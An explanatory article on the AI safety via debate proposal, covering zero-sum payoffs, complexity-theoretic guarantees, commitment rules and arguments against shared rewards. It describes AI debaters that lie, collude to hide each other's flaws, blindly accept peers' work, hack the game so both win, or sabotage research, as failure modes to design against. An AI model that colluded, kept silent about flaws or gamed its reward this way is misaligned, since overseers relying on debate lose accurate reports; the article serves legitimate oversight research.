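# Why AI safety via debate depends on the debaters opposing each other at every turn

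## How the debate game works and what makes it zero-sum

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that are more capable than the people in charge of them. Two AI systems argue over a question in front of a judge, either a person or a weaker model, and the judge picks a winner. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser by the same amount. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) still counts it among the primary approaches to supervising such systems.

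### Judging work one could not do

Developers train AI models partly through human feedback. People rate a model's outputs, and the model learns to produce more of the kind they rate highly. This method requires raters who can tell good work from bad.

People can often judge work that they could not do themselves. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving gives the example of someone who could never do a flip but can still see that a gymnast has done one gracefully. Other work looks fine but has a flaw that the rater would recognise only if someone pointed it out. A harder case is when the alleged flaw may itself be a mistake, which someone then has to show. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language account of the proposal, mentions an agent that coordinates a large set of industrial robots. *An alignment safety case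 sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and sabotages it with false results. The general problem, which researchers call scalable oversight, is how to give a system accurate feedback when the judges have limited skill and time.

Debate grew out of Irving's idea of using one module to explain an answer, another to explain that explanation, and so on. For a long time this seemed absurdly complicated. Then the program AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, which showed how well machine learning could do at two-player contests. If each module's job is to find flaws in the previous module's output, the whole series becomes a contest of that kind.

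### The rules

The simplest version of the 2018 game has five rules:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum: each debater maximises its own probability of winning.

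The judge follows instructions in ordinary language, such as to pick the debater who said the most useful true thing. Because judging takes people's time, a model trained to predict human verdicts can replace the human judge in most debates. Training against an opponent who attacks its answers should teach a debater to open with the answer that best withstands attack. After training, a user can therefore take the opening answer (step 2) and skip the rest of the debate.

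The rules don't require either debater to lie. Both may defend the same answer, and Irving and colleagues saw it as an advantage that neither debater is assigned to fool the judge. Experimenters often assign one debater a false answer, though, to test directly whether honesty wins. In some later versions, only one debater, called the proposer, gives an answer, and a critic attacks it.

The original paper gives the fifth rule very little space. Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, criticises it for mentioning the zero-sum aspect only briefly and for neither formalising nor analysing the game. That is a little harsh, since the original paper's main theorem concerns optimal play in such a game, but the paper does leave others to explain most of why the payoffs must be opposed.

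### One line of argument for a whole tree

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a traveller who asks where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali. A judge who stopped here would choose Bali, because it sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, which makes Alaska look like the right answer. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks, which makes Bali look right again.

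The judge's opinion flips at every turn, so the judge's certainty is a poor signal for when to stop. The debate ends when one debater resigns because it has no further statement that it believes would change the judge's mind. A debater also may not switch to a new answer. If Alice had responded to Bob's suggestion of Bali by switching from Alaska to Hawaii, Bob should win, because Bali was a sufficient counter to Alaska. This rule would be strange between friends, who learn from each other as they talk, but Irving and colleagues have in mind the end of training, when both debaters already use the best arguments available.

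For a question about where to go on vacation, the complete reason for the right answer is a tree of every point and counterpoint about beaches, weather, the month and other destinations. With ten plausible statements at each turn, four turns allow 10,000 different debates, and the judge reads only one of them. Debate can also save the judge from reading long outputs in full. Each debater could write a 300-page book, and if one book had a malicious argument buried in the middle, the opponent would only have to point to that passage to beat it.

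One path can stand in for the whole tree only because, at each turn, the speaker picks the statement that most damages the opponent. If Alice doesn't answer one of Bob's claims, the judge can infer that she had no good reply, much as an amateur watching two Go professionals can learn which of them is stronger without understanding the moves. Under optimal play, this works for every question in the complexity class PSPACE. But if Bob knows about expedited passports and doesn't mention them, the transcript ends with the passport problem, the traveller goes to Alaska, and the judge can't tell from the transcript that anything is missing.

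### Why the debaters have nothing to trade

The payoff rule should stop Bob from keeping quiet. *Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games* (2012) defines a zero-sum game as one in which the two players' payoffs always add up to zero. Debate fits this definition after a trivial adjustment. If Alice wins with probability *p*, Bob wins with probability 1 − *p*. These always add up to one, so subtracting a half from each makes them add up to zero. The total does not matter as long as it is constant.

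The table shows an example in which Alice gives either a sound answer or a flawed one that sounds slightly better, and Bob either attacks her answer or lets it pass. The entries are winning probabilities, invented for illustration.

| | Bob attacks | Bob lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice's answer is sound** | Alice 0.80, Bob 0.20 | Alice 0.90, Bob 0.10 |
| **Alice's answer is flawed** | Alice 0.20, Bob 0.80 | Alice 0.95, Bob 0.05 |

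No cell is better than another for both players, and this holds for any payoffs that add up to the same total, *c*, in every cell. When play moves from one outcome to another, Alice's change plus Bob's change is *c* − *c* = 0, so whatever one gains, the other loses. The same holds for average payoffs, so the two can't both gain by agreeing to let a coin flip decide the outcome.

Suppose Alice has given a flawed answer and wants Bob to stay silent about it. If he does, Alice gains 0.75 and Bob loses 0.75, so fully compensating Bob would use up Alice's entire gain. Taking turns does not help either. If Bob lets Alice's flawed answer pass today and Alice does the same for Bob tomorrow, each collects 0.95 + 0.05 = 1 over the two debates. If they had both given sound answers and attacked each other's, each would have collected 0.80 + 0.20, also 1. The deal gains them nothing, and Bob could break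 it on the first day and get 0.80 instead of 0.05. Irving and colleagues make the general point that repetition does not change optimal play in a zero-sum game.

*Strategies of Play*, a Stanford web page on game theory, says of zero-sum games that "No cooperation is possible." But the players' expected payoffs have a constant sum only if both use the same probabilities. If Alice thinks a line of argument gives her a 60% chance of winning, and Bob thinks it gives him 60%, both will prefer it to an even contest. A reader raised this problem in a comment on Kovařík's *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* (2020). Kovařík conceded it and gave the example that if I think something is chocolate, and you hate me and think it is poison, we will cooperate in my eating it. Kovařík had assumed that the debaters are copies of each other, which removes most such cases. The claim that cooperation is impossible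 also covers only payoffs within the game. Irving and colleagues themselves imagined a debater that hacks the software so that both sides win forever, at which point the game is no longer zero-sum.

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In the table, Bob does better by attacking whichever answer Alice gives, and when Bob attacks, Alice does better with the sound answer. The top left cell is therefore the equilibrium. Alice is honest there only because Bob attacks. If he accepted every answer, the flawed one would give her 0.95 and the sound one 0.90. Irving and colleagues hoped that real debate would work the same way, with both debaters in every equilibrium trying to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

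"AI safety via debate" proposed looking for such equilibria through self-play, in which a model learns by playing against itself or its earlier versions. The task gets harder as the model improves, because its opponent improves too. Shared weights also keep the sides evenly matched, which matters because a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob could not refute. Self-play had produced superhuman Go programs by 2018, but OpenAI warned that no theory guarantees it will reach optimal play in debate.

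### Harder to lie than to refute a lie

Opposed payoffs give Bob a reason to attack, but they don't ensure that the attack succeeds. For that, Irving and colleagues rely on what they call their central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

The payoff rule alone doesn't determine whether the sound answer wins. Suppose the left column of the table instead gave a sound answer a 0.40 probability of winning under attack and a flawed one 0.60. The two players' probabilities of winning would still add to one in every cell, and Bob would still do best to attack. But Alice would now do best with the flawed answer, so in equilibrium she would give it and usually win. Whether a given judge favors sound or flawed answers under attack, on a given kind of question, is an empirical matter, as Irving and colleagues say.

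"AI Safety via Debate" is optimistic because a lie has to fit the facts around it. In one of the paper's examples, two people debate whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. The honest debater points to the cat's green eye. The liar has to call it a blade of grass and then explain why there is no green just above or below it. Eventually the dispute comes down to a single pixel, which the honest debater reveals.

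"AI Safety via Debate" also reports a machine version with handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image and took turns revealing a total of six pixels to a weak classifier that acted as judge. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge was right 59.4% of the time on six random pixels, 88.9% after a debate in which the liar had to name the false digit in advance, and 74.4% when the liar could adapt the lie during the game. Both debates were equally zero-sum, so accuracy fell because the second set of rules made lying easier. The programs could also reveal only real pixels, whereas debaters who use sentences can make false statements.

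When language models judge debates, the results vary by model. In one comparison in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.26% to 78.95%, though the drop was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

### A different thing with nearly the same name

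Much of the literature uses "multi-agent debate" for a different technique, in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. They aim to produce a better final answer than any one model's first attempt. This technique does not require a judge or opposed rewards. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) notes the alternative name "multi-agent deliberation", which is less confusing but has not caught on.

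*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du et al., 2023) found that models usually converged on a single answer after several rounds. It describes the models as relatively "agreeable", possibly because of training on human feedback, and reports that prompting them to be more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. Convergence is the aim in that setting, but it is much weaker evidence of correctness when debate is used for oversight. Two debaters may agree because the answer is right or because neither has any reason to object, and the judge probably can't tell which, since a judge who could would have little need for the debate.

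So applying a finding about one technique to the other requires an argument. Some work does address both. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, use "multi-agent debate" for the whole family. They divide it by incentives into competitive designs, where each debater tries to win over a judge, and consensus-seeking designs. The competitive category includes debate for oversight.

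### Three views of what opposition contributes

Kovařík argues that full opposition is essential when people use debate to check an AI's answers, because any shared reward can give one debater a reason not to point out the other's flaws. Barnes and Christiano argue in *Debate update* (2020) that opposition is not enough, because a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know is wrong but in which neither can find the error. Chen and colleagues argue that cooperation would serve the judge better, because debaters who compete to win will mislead, while debaters who both aim to inform the judge will supply evidence the other has missed.

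## The case that the critic must attack at every turn

The strongest support for Kovařík's view that debate needs full opposition comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with modest computing power can settle questions far harder than any it could answer or even check alone. They considered rewarding both debaters for acting honestly, but rejected the idea because debate relies on one debater pointing out the other's flaws, "which requires an adversarial game". The proof depends on the critic finding a winning attack at every turn, and a single friendly reply can let a false claim through.

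### Finding, checking and refuting

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every yes answer has a short proof, called a witness, that a computer can check in polynomial time, though finding the witness may take far longer.

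Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* illustrates the difference with a route through 24,978 places in Sweden. Keld Helsgaun found the route, which is 855,597 units long, in March 2003. Anyone with the map data could add up the distances, so the route was a witness for the claim that a round trip of that length exists. To prove that no shorter trip exists, which is a claim about every possible route, researchers needed another fourteen months and the equivalent of about 85 years of computing on one machine.

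A debate could handle the second claim quickly. Alice presents her route, and Bob presents a shorter one if he can find it. The judge only has to add up two sets of distances. If Bob can search all the routes and offers nothing, the judge can conclude that Alice's route is the shortest, but only if Bob would have presented a shorter one had he found it.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains P and NP. It also includes playing Go perfectly with a turn limit, and simulating a physical process for an exponential number of steps, as long as the description of the process's current state stays small.

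Nobody has yet proved that these classes differ. In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Afterwards, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". If P equals PSPACE, a polynomial-time judge could in principle answer all of these questions alone, and debate would not extend what the judge can decide. Most researchers expect the classes to differ, and the theoretical case for debate assumes that they do.

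### A debate written as a formula

Irving and colleagues apply these classes to debate by replacing the human judge with a polynomial-time program, *H*. It reads the question *q* and the debaters' statements, and outputs 1 if Alice's claim stands and 0 otherwise. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

If *H* answers the question alone, it can handle the problems in P. Irving and colleagues compare this to supervised learning, in which a model imitates answers that people supply. If Alice may submit one statement *x*, the judge can handle NP, because *x* can be a witness. They compare this to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and people rate the results. Now let Bob reply with a statement *y*. Alice's claim stands if

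∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

or in words: there is a statement *x* such that for every reply *y*, the judge sides with Alice.

Bob gives only one reply, but if he plays perfectly, that reply is enough to check the formula's "for every" condition. He wants the judge to output 0, so if any reply would achieve that, he gives one that does. If he still loses, every other reply he could have given would have lost too.

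In a longer debate, Alice can win if there is a move for her such that, for every reply by Bob, there is another move for her, and so on until the judge decides in her favor. Each extra turn takes the debate up one level of the polynomial hierarchy. The levels are Σ₁P (another name for NP), Σ₂P, Σ₃P and so on, where the number counts the alternating blocks of "there is" and "for every". If the number of turns can grow as a polynomial in the length of the question, the debate reaches PSPACE. By the theorem, for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play in a debate of polynomial length solves it.

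The proof is two sentences long because the hard part is a textbook result. Every problem in PSPACE can be written as such a formula, with polynomially many moves and a polynomial-time *H* at the end. Irving and colleagues give Alice the "there is" moves, give Bob the "for every" moves and make *H* the judge. Debate can't solve problems outside PSPACE, because a computer can work out who wins by trying every line of play in turn, with only enough memory for the current line.

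Irving and colleagues call this an analogy because they don't expect any practical learning algorithm to play perfectly on such problems. The theorem concerns how much the judge's weakness would limit debate if the debaters themselves had no limits.

### What one friendly reply does

Suppose that at one turn Bob cooperates and gives the reply that helps Alice most instead of the one that hurts her most. Alice now survives that turn if at least one possible reply would let her win, so the formula's "for every" at that turn becomes "there is".

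The smallest example has two moves. Alice writes 0 or 1. Bob sees it and writes 0 or 1, and Alice wins if the digits match. Suppose Alice claims she can force a match. Her claim is false, because Bob can always write the other digit. But if Bob is friendly, he copies her digit, and the judge accepts the claim.

Changing "for every" to "there is" can make the judge accept false claims but never reject true ones. Whatever holds for every reply also holds for at least one, so the judge still accepts every claim that would have stood under the original formula. That formula defines which claims are true, so any additional claim the judge accepts is false. A careless Bob who replies at random does less harm than a friendly one, because he sometimes finds a good attack by luck.

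How much the lapse reduces the debate's reach depends on the number of turns. In a five-move debate, for example, Alice makes the first, third and fifth moves.

| What Bob does | The formula | After merging neighbours | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks at both turns | ∃ ∀ ∃ ∀ ∃ | ∃ ∀ ∃ ∀ ∃ | Σ₅P |
| Helps at move 2, attacks at move 4 | ∃ ∃ ∃ ∀ ∃ | ∃ ∀ ∃ | Σ₃P |
| Helps at both turns | ∃ ∃ ∃ ∃ ∃ | ∃ | NP |

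When Bob helps at move 2, the first three moves all serve Alice, and she could have written them as one long statement. The five alternating blocks shrink to three, so the formula loses two alternations. Any lapse between two of Alice's moves has the same effect. If Bob has the last word and wastes it, the formula loses only one alternation, because Alice has no move after it. If Bob helps at every turn, the whole debate becomes a monologue and the judge is back to checking a witness, which developers could have had from a single model trained on human ratings.

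When the number of turns grows polynomially with the size of the question, one lapse by Bob need not shrink the class of problems that debate can decide. A debate of 1,000 alternating moves becomes one of 998 blocks, and a polynomial minus two is still a polynomial. Someone who knew in advance which turn Bob would waste could design a judge whose verdict did not depend on that turn, and such debates would still cover all of PSPACE. But a user has one judge and one question, and for that pair the lapse can change the answer from no to yes, as it does in the game with two digits.

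If Bob misses his best attack but can still win from the resulting position, he can recover later. The mistake loses him the game when it gives Alice a position from which she can win whatever he does. How often that happens depends on the rules of the debate, and under some rules it happens every time Bob misses his best attack.

### True claims need nothing from the critic

The guarantee has two halves, and a lapse damages only one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, define them for a proposer *A* and a critic *B* who each have a prescribed honest strategy:

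- **Completeness.** If the claim is true and *A* plays as prescribed, the judge accepts with probability at least *c*, whatever critic *A* faces.
- **Soundness.** If the claim is false and *B* plays as prescribed, the judge accepts with probability at most *s*, whatever proposer *B* faces.

Here *c* is above one half and *s* is below it. In a game without randomness, *c* is 1 and *s* is 0, so the honest side always wins.

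Completeness holds whatever the critic does. A true claim wins if Alice defends it properly, whether Bob attacks well, stays silent or helps her. Soundness holds against a proposer with unlimited computing power, but only if the critic follows the prescribed strategy. Neither guarantee would apply if the two debaters colluded over a false claim.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives one condition for a true claim and one for a false claim, and the honest debater has the "there is" moves in both. If the claim is false, then for every opening by Alice there is a reply by Bob such that, for every further move by Alice, there is another reply by Bob, and so on until the judge rejects the claim. A good attack therefore exists at each turn, but Bob still has to find it and choose to use it.

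The judge therefore can't tell whether Alice won because her claim was true or because Bob let a false one pass. This matters after training, when the two models in the 2023 scheme keep debating with no human involved. Users trust the proposer's output unless the critic points out a flaw, so the critic's silence counts as approval.

The case for a critic is strongest where human judgment sets the standard, which is also where developers most want to use debate. For some other problems, a judge can manage without a second debater. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true answer in PSPACE, and has very little chance of passing off a false one. The verifier's random questions do the job of the critic, and opposition would be merely convenient if this method worked everywhere. But it works only when the problem has an exact mathematical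 definition. When a person judges whether a contract clause is fair, the debaters and the computer get the verdict but no formula for how the person reached it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that Shamir's theorem is false once a computation can consult a black box of this kind, but a judge can still verify such computations efficiently if two provers compete.

### A false count of the primes

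Irving and colleagues give a protocol for counting prime numbers that makes the critic's job concrete. In a small version, Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16. The correct count is six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13.

The judge can't count that high but can add, and can test a single number. So Alice has to divide her count between the lower and upper halves of the range. The two parts must add up to seven, so at least one must be wrong. Bob picks the half he says is wrong, Alice divides her count for that half in the same way, and they continue until one number is left.

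| Range | Alice's count | True count | Alice's split | True split | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 | 2 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 8 to 11 |
| 8 to 11 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 8 to 9 |
| 8 to 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 9 |

Alice now has to claim that 9 is prime. The judge sees that 9 is 3 × 3, and Bob wins. If Alice had truthfully said six, she could have given the true count for every half, and Bob could not have won.

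Suppose instead that Bob picks the lower half at the first split. Alice said that it contains four primes, which is true, so she can answer honestly from there to the end. The debate might finish on 7, which is prime, as she says, and the judge accepts that there are seven primes below 16. A late mistake also loses Bob the debate. If he makes three correct choices and then picks 8 instead of 9, Alice wins because she correctly said that 8 is not prime.

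Bob can't recover from a mistake in this protocol. Alice needs only one false half at each split, and once Bob picks the true half, everything left to debate is true. If he chooses by tossing a coin, he has a 1 in 16 chance of picking the false half at all four splits.

Each doubling of the range adds a turn. Counting the primes below 2⁴⁰, about 1.1 trillion, takes 40 splits, and the judge still only does additions and tests one number at the end. Suppose Bob picks the wrong half 2% of the time, independently at each turn. He then exposes only 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%, of the lies. To catch 99% of them, he would have to err no more than about once in 4,000 turns.

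If the errors really are independent, repeating the debate fixes this with little extra work. Bob can never win against a true count defended honestly, so a single win proves that Alice lied. Ten debates would expose the lie 99.7% of the time. The judge must not go by the majority, because Alice's lie has a 55% chance of surviving each debate, and more debates would make a majority verdict more likely to be wrong. This is why the 2023 definition puts *s* below one half. But the single-win rule works only if the judge never makes a mistake. A human judge will sometimes rule against an honest Alice, and the rule would then reject a true claim.

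Repeating the debate doesn't help if Bob has a reason to spare Alice, because he will still have that reason in the next debate. It also doesn't help if he can't tell which half is wrong. He can tell in the prime game by counting each half himself, but in an obfuscated argument neither debater can locate the error.

Bob has no less work to do in a protocol with fewer turns. In the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyse, Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob names one step that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation with 2²⁰ steps, about a million, the judge has to read only 23 bits, 20 to find the step and three to check it. The judge can read so little because Bob does nearly all the checking. But a clever Alice makes a single false step and computes everything after it correctly. If Bob names any other step, the judge finds it correct and sides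 with Alice. If Bob guessed, he would catch her about once in a million debates, the same odds as guessing correctly at 20 splits in a row.

### A critic who agrees

The prime example assumes that both debaters already know how the judge will decide. In training they have to find this out, and a critic who doesn't attack can keep the proposer from ever learning the right answer. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) models training as a long series of debates and constructs an example in which this happens.

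The same yes-or-no question comes up in every round. Alice states an answer and backs it with one of two arguments, and Bob then replies yes or no. If Alice uses the good argument, the judge reaches the right answer whatever Bob replies, but if she uses the bad one, the judge adopts Bob's reply. Alice doesn't know which argument is good. She starts with a random combination of answer and argument, keeps it as long as she wins, and switches to an untried one when she loses.

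There is a one-in-four chance that Alice starts with the wrong answer and the bad argument. If Bob repeats whatever answer she gives, the judge follows him and Alice wins. She then has no reason to change, so she gives the wrong answer in every later round. On average, at least a quarter of all answers are wrong, however long training continues. If Bob always contradicts Alice instead, the expected number of wrong answers across all rounds is at most 1.5.

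Scoring Bob by his worst case is plausible, but it doesn't penalise the agreeable strategy. In the worst case, Alice plays so well that Bob loses every round whatever he does, so every strategy counts as optimal. Lechner and colleagues propose scoring Bob by regret instead, which leaves out the rounds that no critic could have won. Agreeing with a wrong answer then counts against him, and contradicting Alice is his best strategy. They built the example to separate the two ways of scoring, so the figure of a quarter is not an estimate of how often real training would go wrong. They also construct a case in which cooperating debaters learn better than opposed ones.

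### An attack needs a fixed target

Bob caught Alice at 9 because she couldn't take back her earlier counts. Suppose she could. When Bob picks the upper half, Alice changes her count there to two primes and her count for the lower half to five. The total is still seven, but the lie is now in the half Bob didn't pick. If he goes back for it, she moves it again, so even a perfect critic can't win under those rules.

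The same rule applies to arguments in words. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice says that a certain lemma contains the first mistake. By saying "first", she commits to accepting everything before that lemma. Without that commitment, she could respond to each defence by rejecting some earlier statement, and the debate would never reach a step simple enough for the judge to check.

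"AI safety via debate" (2018) measured how much commitment helps the honest debater in an experiment with handwritten digits. When the liar had to name a false digit in advance, the honest debater's win rate rose by 14.5 percentage points with six revealed pixels and by 25.5 points, from 59.7% to 85.2%, with four. The honest debater did worst when it moved first with four pixels against an uncommitted liar, winning only 51.0% of games. The judge alone, shown four random pixels, identified 48.2% of the digits.

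The debaters were search programs that tried out 10,000 continuations before each move, so both sides played to win in both versions. To model a committed liar, Irving and colleagues played out all nine possible lies for each image and counted the image as a loss for the honest debater if any of them succeeded. This let the liar use the best lie for each image, yet it still lost more often than when it did not have to commit. Some of the difference comes from the scoring, because an uncommitted liar won if any of the nine wrong digits looked likelier than the true one, while a committed liar had to achieve this with one particular digit.

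The lies that succeeded despite commitment were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because the rules let debaters reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. The honest debater therefore couldn't give the best reply to a false 8, which is to point to a black pixel where an 8 would have a white stroke.

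## The case against rewards that both debaters share

If the guarantee fails when the critic, Bob, goes easy on a false claim, the payoffs have to make him want to attack. Kovařík's post discusses well-meant changes to the payoffs that would make Bob prefer to keep quiet. One penalises both debaters when a debate ends inconclusively, and another rewards both when each proposes a good solution. Kovařík argues that both changes would very likely break debate as a safety method, although either would probably make an ordinary discussion between people more productive.

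### Why there is a second model

Kovařík starts with a single powerful AI system that earns a reward if a person likes its answer. He assumes its developers have already dealt with the obvious dangers, such as the system escaping or tampering with its reward. Adding a second copy helps in two ways. If the system suggests pancakes for dinner, a person who can't say how good the suggestion is can still compare it with another dish. Each copy also earns a reward for exposing flaws in the other's answer.

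On this account, the critic's job is to find flaws that the judge would miss, and any rule that makes both debaters lose when the critic speaks up interferes with that. Kovařík limits the argument to this use of debate. He accepts that penalising both sides for confusing the judge might make sense if the aim were to improve the judge's reasoning. That is closer to the aim of Chen and colleagues, who give both debaters the same payoff for informing the judge. Kovařík is also quite uncertain whether checking answers should be the default way to understand debate.

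### A fatal flaw that is hard to explain

Suppose Bob notices a fatal flaw in Alice's proposal that is hard to explain. If he says nothing, each of them wins half the time. If he points it out, he has a 10% chance of confusing the judge, and otherwise he wins 55% of the time. The 10% and the five-point gain are Kovařík's numbers, and the even starting odds are this report's assumption.

If confusion leads to a draw, worth half a win to each side, then speaking up gives Bob

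0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.545.

If confusion means that both debaters lose, the second term disappears and he gets only 0.495.

| | Bob stays silent | Bob speaks, confusion is a draw | Bob speaks, confusion means both lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bob** | 0.500 | 0.545 | 0.495 |
| **Alice** | 0.500 | 0.455 | 0.405 |
| **Total** | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.900 |

Under the both-lose rule, Bob does better by staying silent, so the judge never hears about a fatal flaw. Alice benefits even more from his silence, since his speaking up would lower her payoff by 0.095 and his by 0.005. The payoffs no longer have a constant sum, so silence can be better for both debaters, and they can reach it without making a deal.

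Let *d* be the amount by which pointing out the flaw raises Bob's chance of winning when the judge is not confused. Under the draw rule, he expects 0.9(0.5 + *d*) + 0.05, which simplifies to 0.5 + 0.9*d*, so speaking beats silence whenever *d* is above zero. Under the both-lose rule, he needs 0.9(0.5 + *d*) to exceed 0.5, so *d* must be more than about 5.6 percentage points, which is slightly above Kovařík's five.

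Bob needs a larger advantage when a flaw is harder to explain. If the chance of confusion is 25%, he needs more than 16.7 points. If it is 50%, he breaks even only if he is certain to win whenever the judge understands him. The both-lose rule therefore discourages Bob most from raising the flaws that the judge is least likely to understand without help. It also gives Alice a reason to prefer proposals whose flaws take a long time to explain.

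The draw rule keeps the total constant, but when the odds are uneven, a losing debater can gain by confusing the judge. For example, if Bob would win only 20% of the time by staying silent, a 10% chance of a draw helps him even if his argument slightly lowers his chance of winning when there is no draw. The other debater loses by the same amount, and so has a strong incentive to clear up the confusion, but may fail.

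### Bonuses for good and honest answers

Rewarding both debaters for good solutions causes a similar problem, because the judge can only reward solutions that look good. Suppose the winner gets 1, each debater gets a bonus of 0.5 if the judge thinks both answers are good, and both answers have hidden flaws. If Bob exposes Alice's flaw, he wins 90% of the time but forfeits the bonus, so he expects 0.9. If both keep quiet, each expects 0.5 from the contest and 0.5 from the bonus, for a total of 1, so Bob does better when both hide the flaws and collect a bonus for bad answers.

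Irving and colleagues had already raised this problem with rewarding both debaters for honesty. Nobody has a definition of honesty that a judge could apply before the debate, so the debaters could collude on statements that sound consistent but are all false. Alice and Bob might both tell the traveller that a passport always arrives within a week. The reward gives both the same reason to say this, so their agreement adds no evidence, even though two witnesses who agree seem more credible than one.

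Even a reward for accuracy can discourage objections if the critic gains nothing from the other side's loss. *PROVE* (2026) studies AI agents that judge one another's work and earn 10 points for a correct verdict. Accepting a peer's work without evidence earns more on average than rejecting it without evidence whenever the peer is right more than half the time. If the peer is right 70% of the time, blind acceptance earns an average of 7 points and blind rejection earns 3. *PROVE* concludes that such collusion "is not a malfunction of the model", since it maximises the reward.

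The obvious fix is to penalize accepting bad work. In the environment that *PROVE* studies, the penalty has to exceed about 11 points to make unsupported acceptance unprofitable, and it has to grow without limit as peers become more reliable. A critic in a zero-sum debate doesn't need such a penalty. The critic loses a point for every point the proposer gains, so it has a reason to look for errors even when most answers are correct.

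### Finer scores that remain opposed

Designers can make rewards more detailed without giving the debaters a shared reward. Irving and colleagues suggest letting the judge give Alice any score *a* between −1 and 1 and giving Bob −*a*. They were thinking of Go, where a player who is behind will start a large fight because only winning counts, not the margin. A losing debater might similarly gamble on a misleading argument.

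Suppose Alice will finish with a score of −0.2 if she argues honestly. If she bluffs, she has a 30% chance of scoring +0.1 and a 70% chance of scoring −0.9, for an average of −0.6. If only winning counts, she should bluff, because she can't win honestly. If her reward is her score, bluffing lowers it by 0.4 on average. Bob's reward is the opposite of hers in both cases, so rewarding scores instead of wins discourages gambling without giving the debaters a shared reward.

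Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, use a similar device for questions whose answer is a number between 0 and 1. They penalise each debater for the distance between its answer and the judge's final belief. To keep the game zero-sum, they also reward it for its opponent's distance. If Alice answers 0.7, Bob answers 0.4 and the judge ends at 0.6, Alice is off by 0.1 and Bob by 0.2, so Alice gains 0.1 and Bob loses 0.1.

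Rewarding each debater for the opponent's error matters because it can give them a reason to present evidence. Suppose the judge starts at 0.5 and would move to 0.6 after seeing the evidence. If each debater were penalized only for its own error, both could answer 0.5, present nothing relevant and lose nothing, so Bob would gain nothing by being accurate. Under Kovařík and Carey's rule, Bob could answer 0.6 and present the evidence, which would gain him 0.1 and lose Alice the same amount. Whenever evidence shifts the judge's belief under this rule, either one debater gains and the other loses, or neither is affected.

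Even so, the judge can end up far from the truth. Suppose the question is whether all 20 bolts in a bridge are sound. Each debater can show the judge ten bolts, and the judge thinks each bolt is as likely to be sound as not. All 20 are in fact sound. The honest debater shows ten sound bolts, and the other talks about a different bridge. The judge now puts the chance that the remaining ten are all sound at about one in a thousand. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair, because one side needs a much longer argument than the other. They also describe stalling, in which a debater raises an unlikely problem that the opponent must spend a turn answering.

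Recent work has mostly kept opposed payoffs. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras define their newer protocol as a two-player zero-sum game. For *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a language model to play both sides of debates about mathematics problems. A weaker model judges by voting eight times. If one debater gets six votes, its reward is 0.75 and the other's is 0.25.

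In some runs, Kenton and colleagues told Bob to act as an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions and mentions only errors that change the outcome. In others, they told him to present the strongest evidence against Alice. Both versions of Bob ended up attacking and nitpicking in the same way. The payoff rule gives Bob nothing when the judge fully accepts Alice's answer, and in the long run that mattered more than his instructions. This supports Kovařík's focus on payoffs. The drawback is that Bob learned to attack correct answers too.

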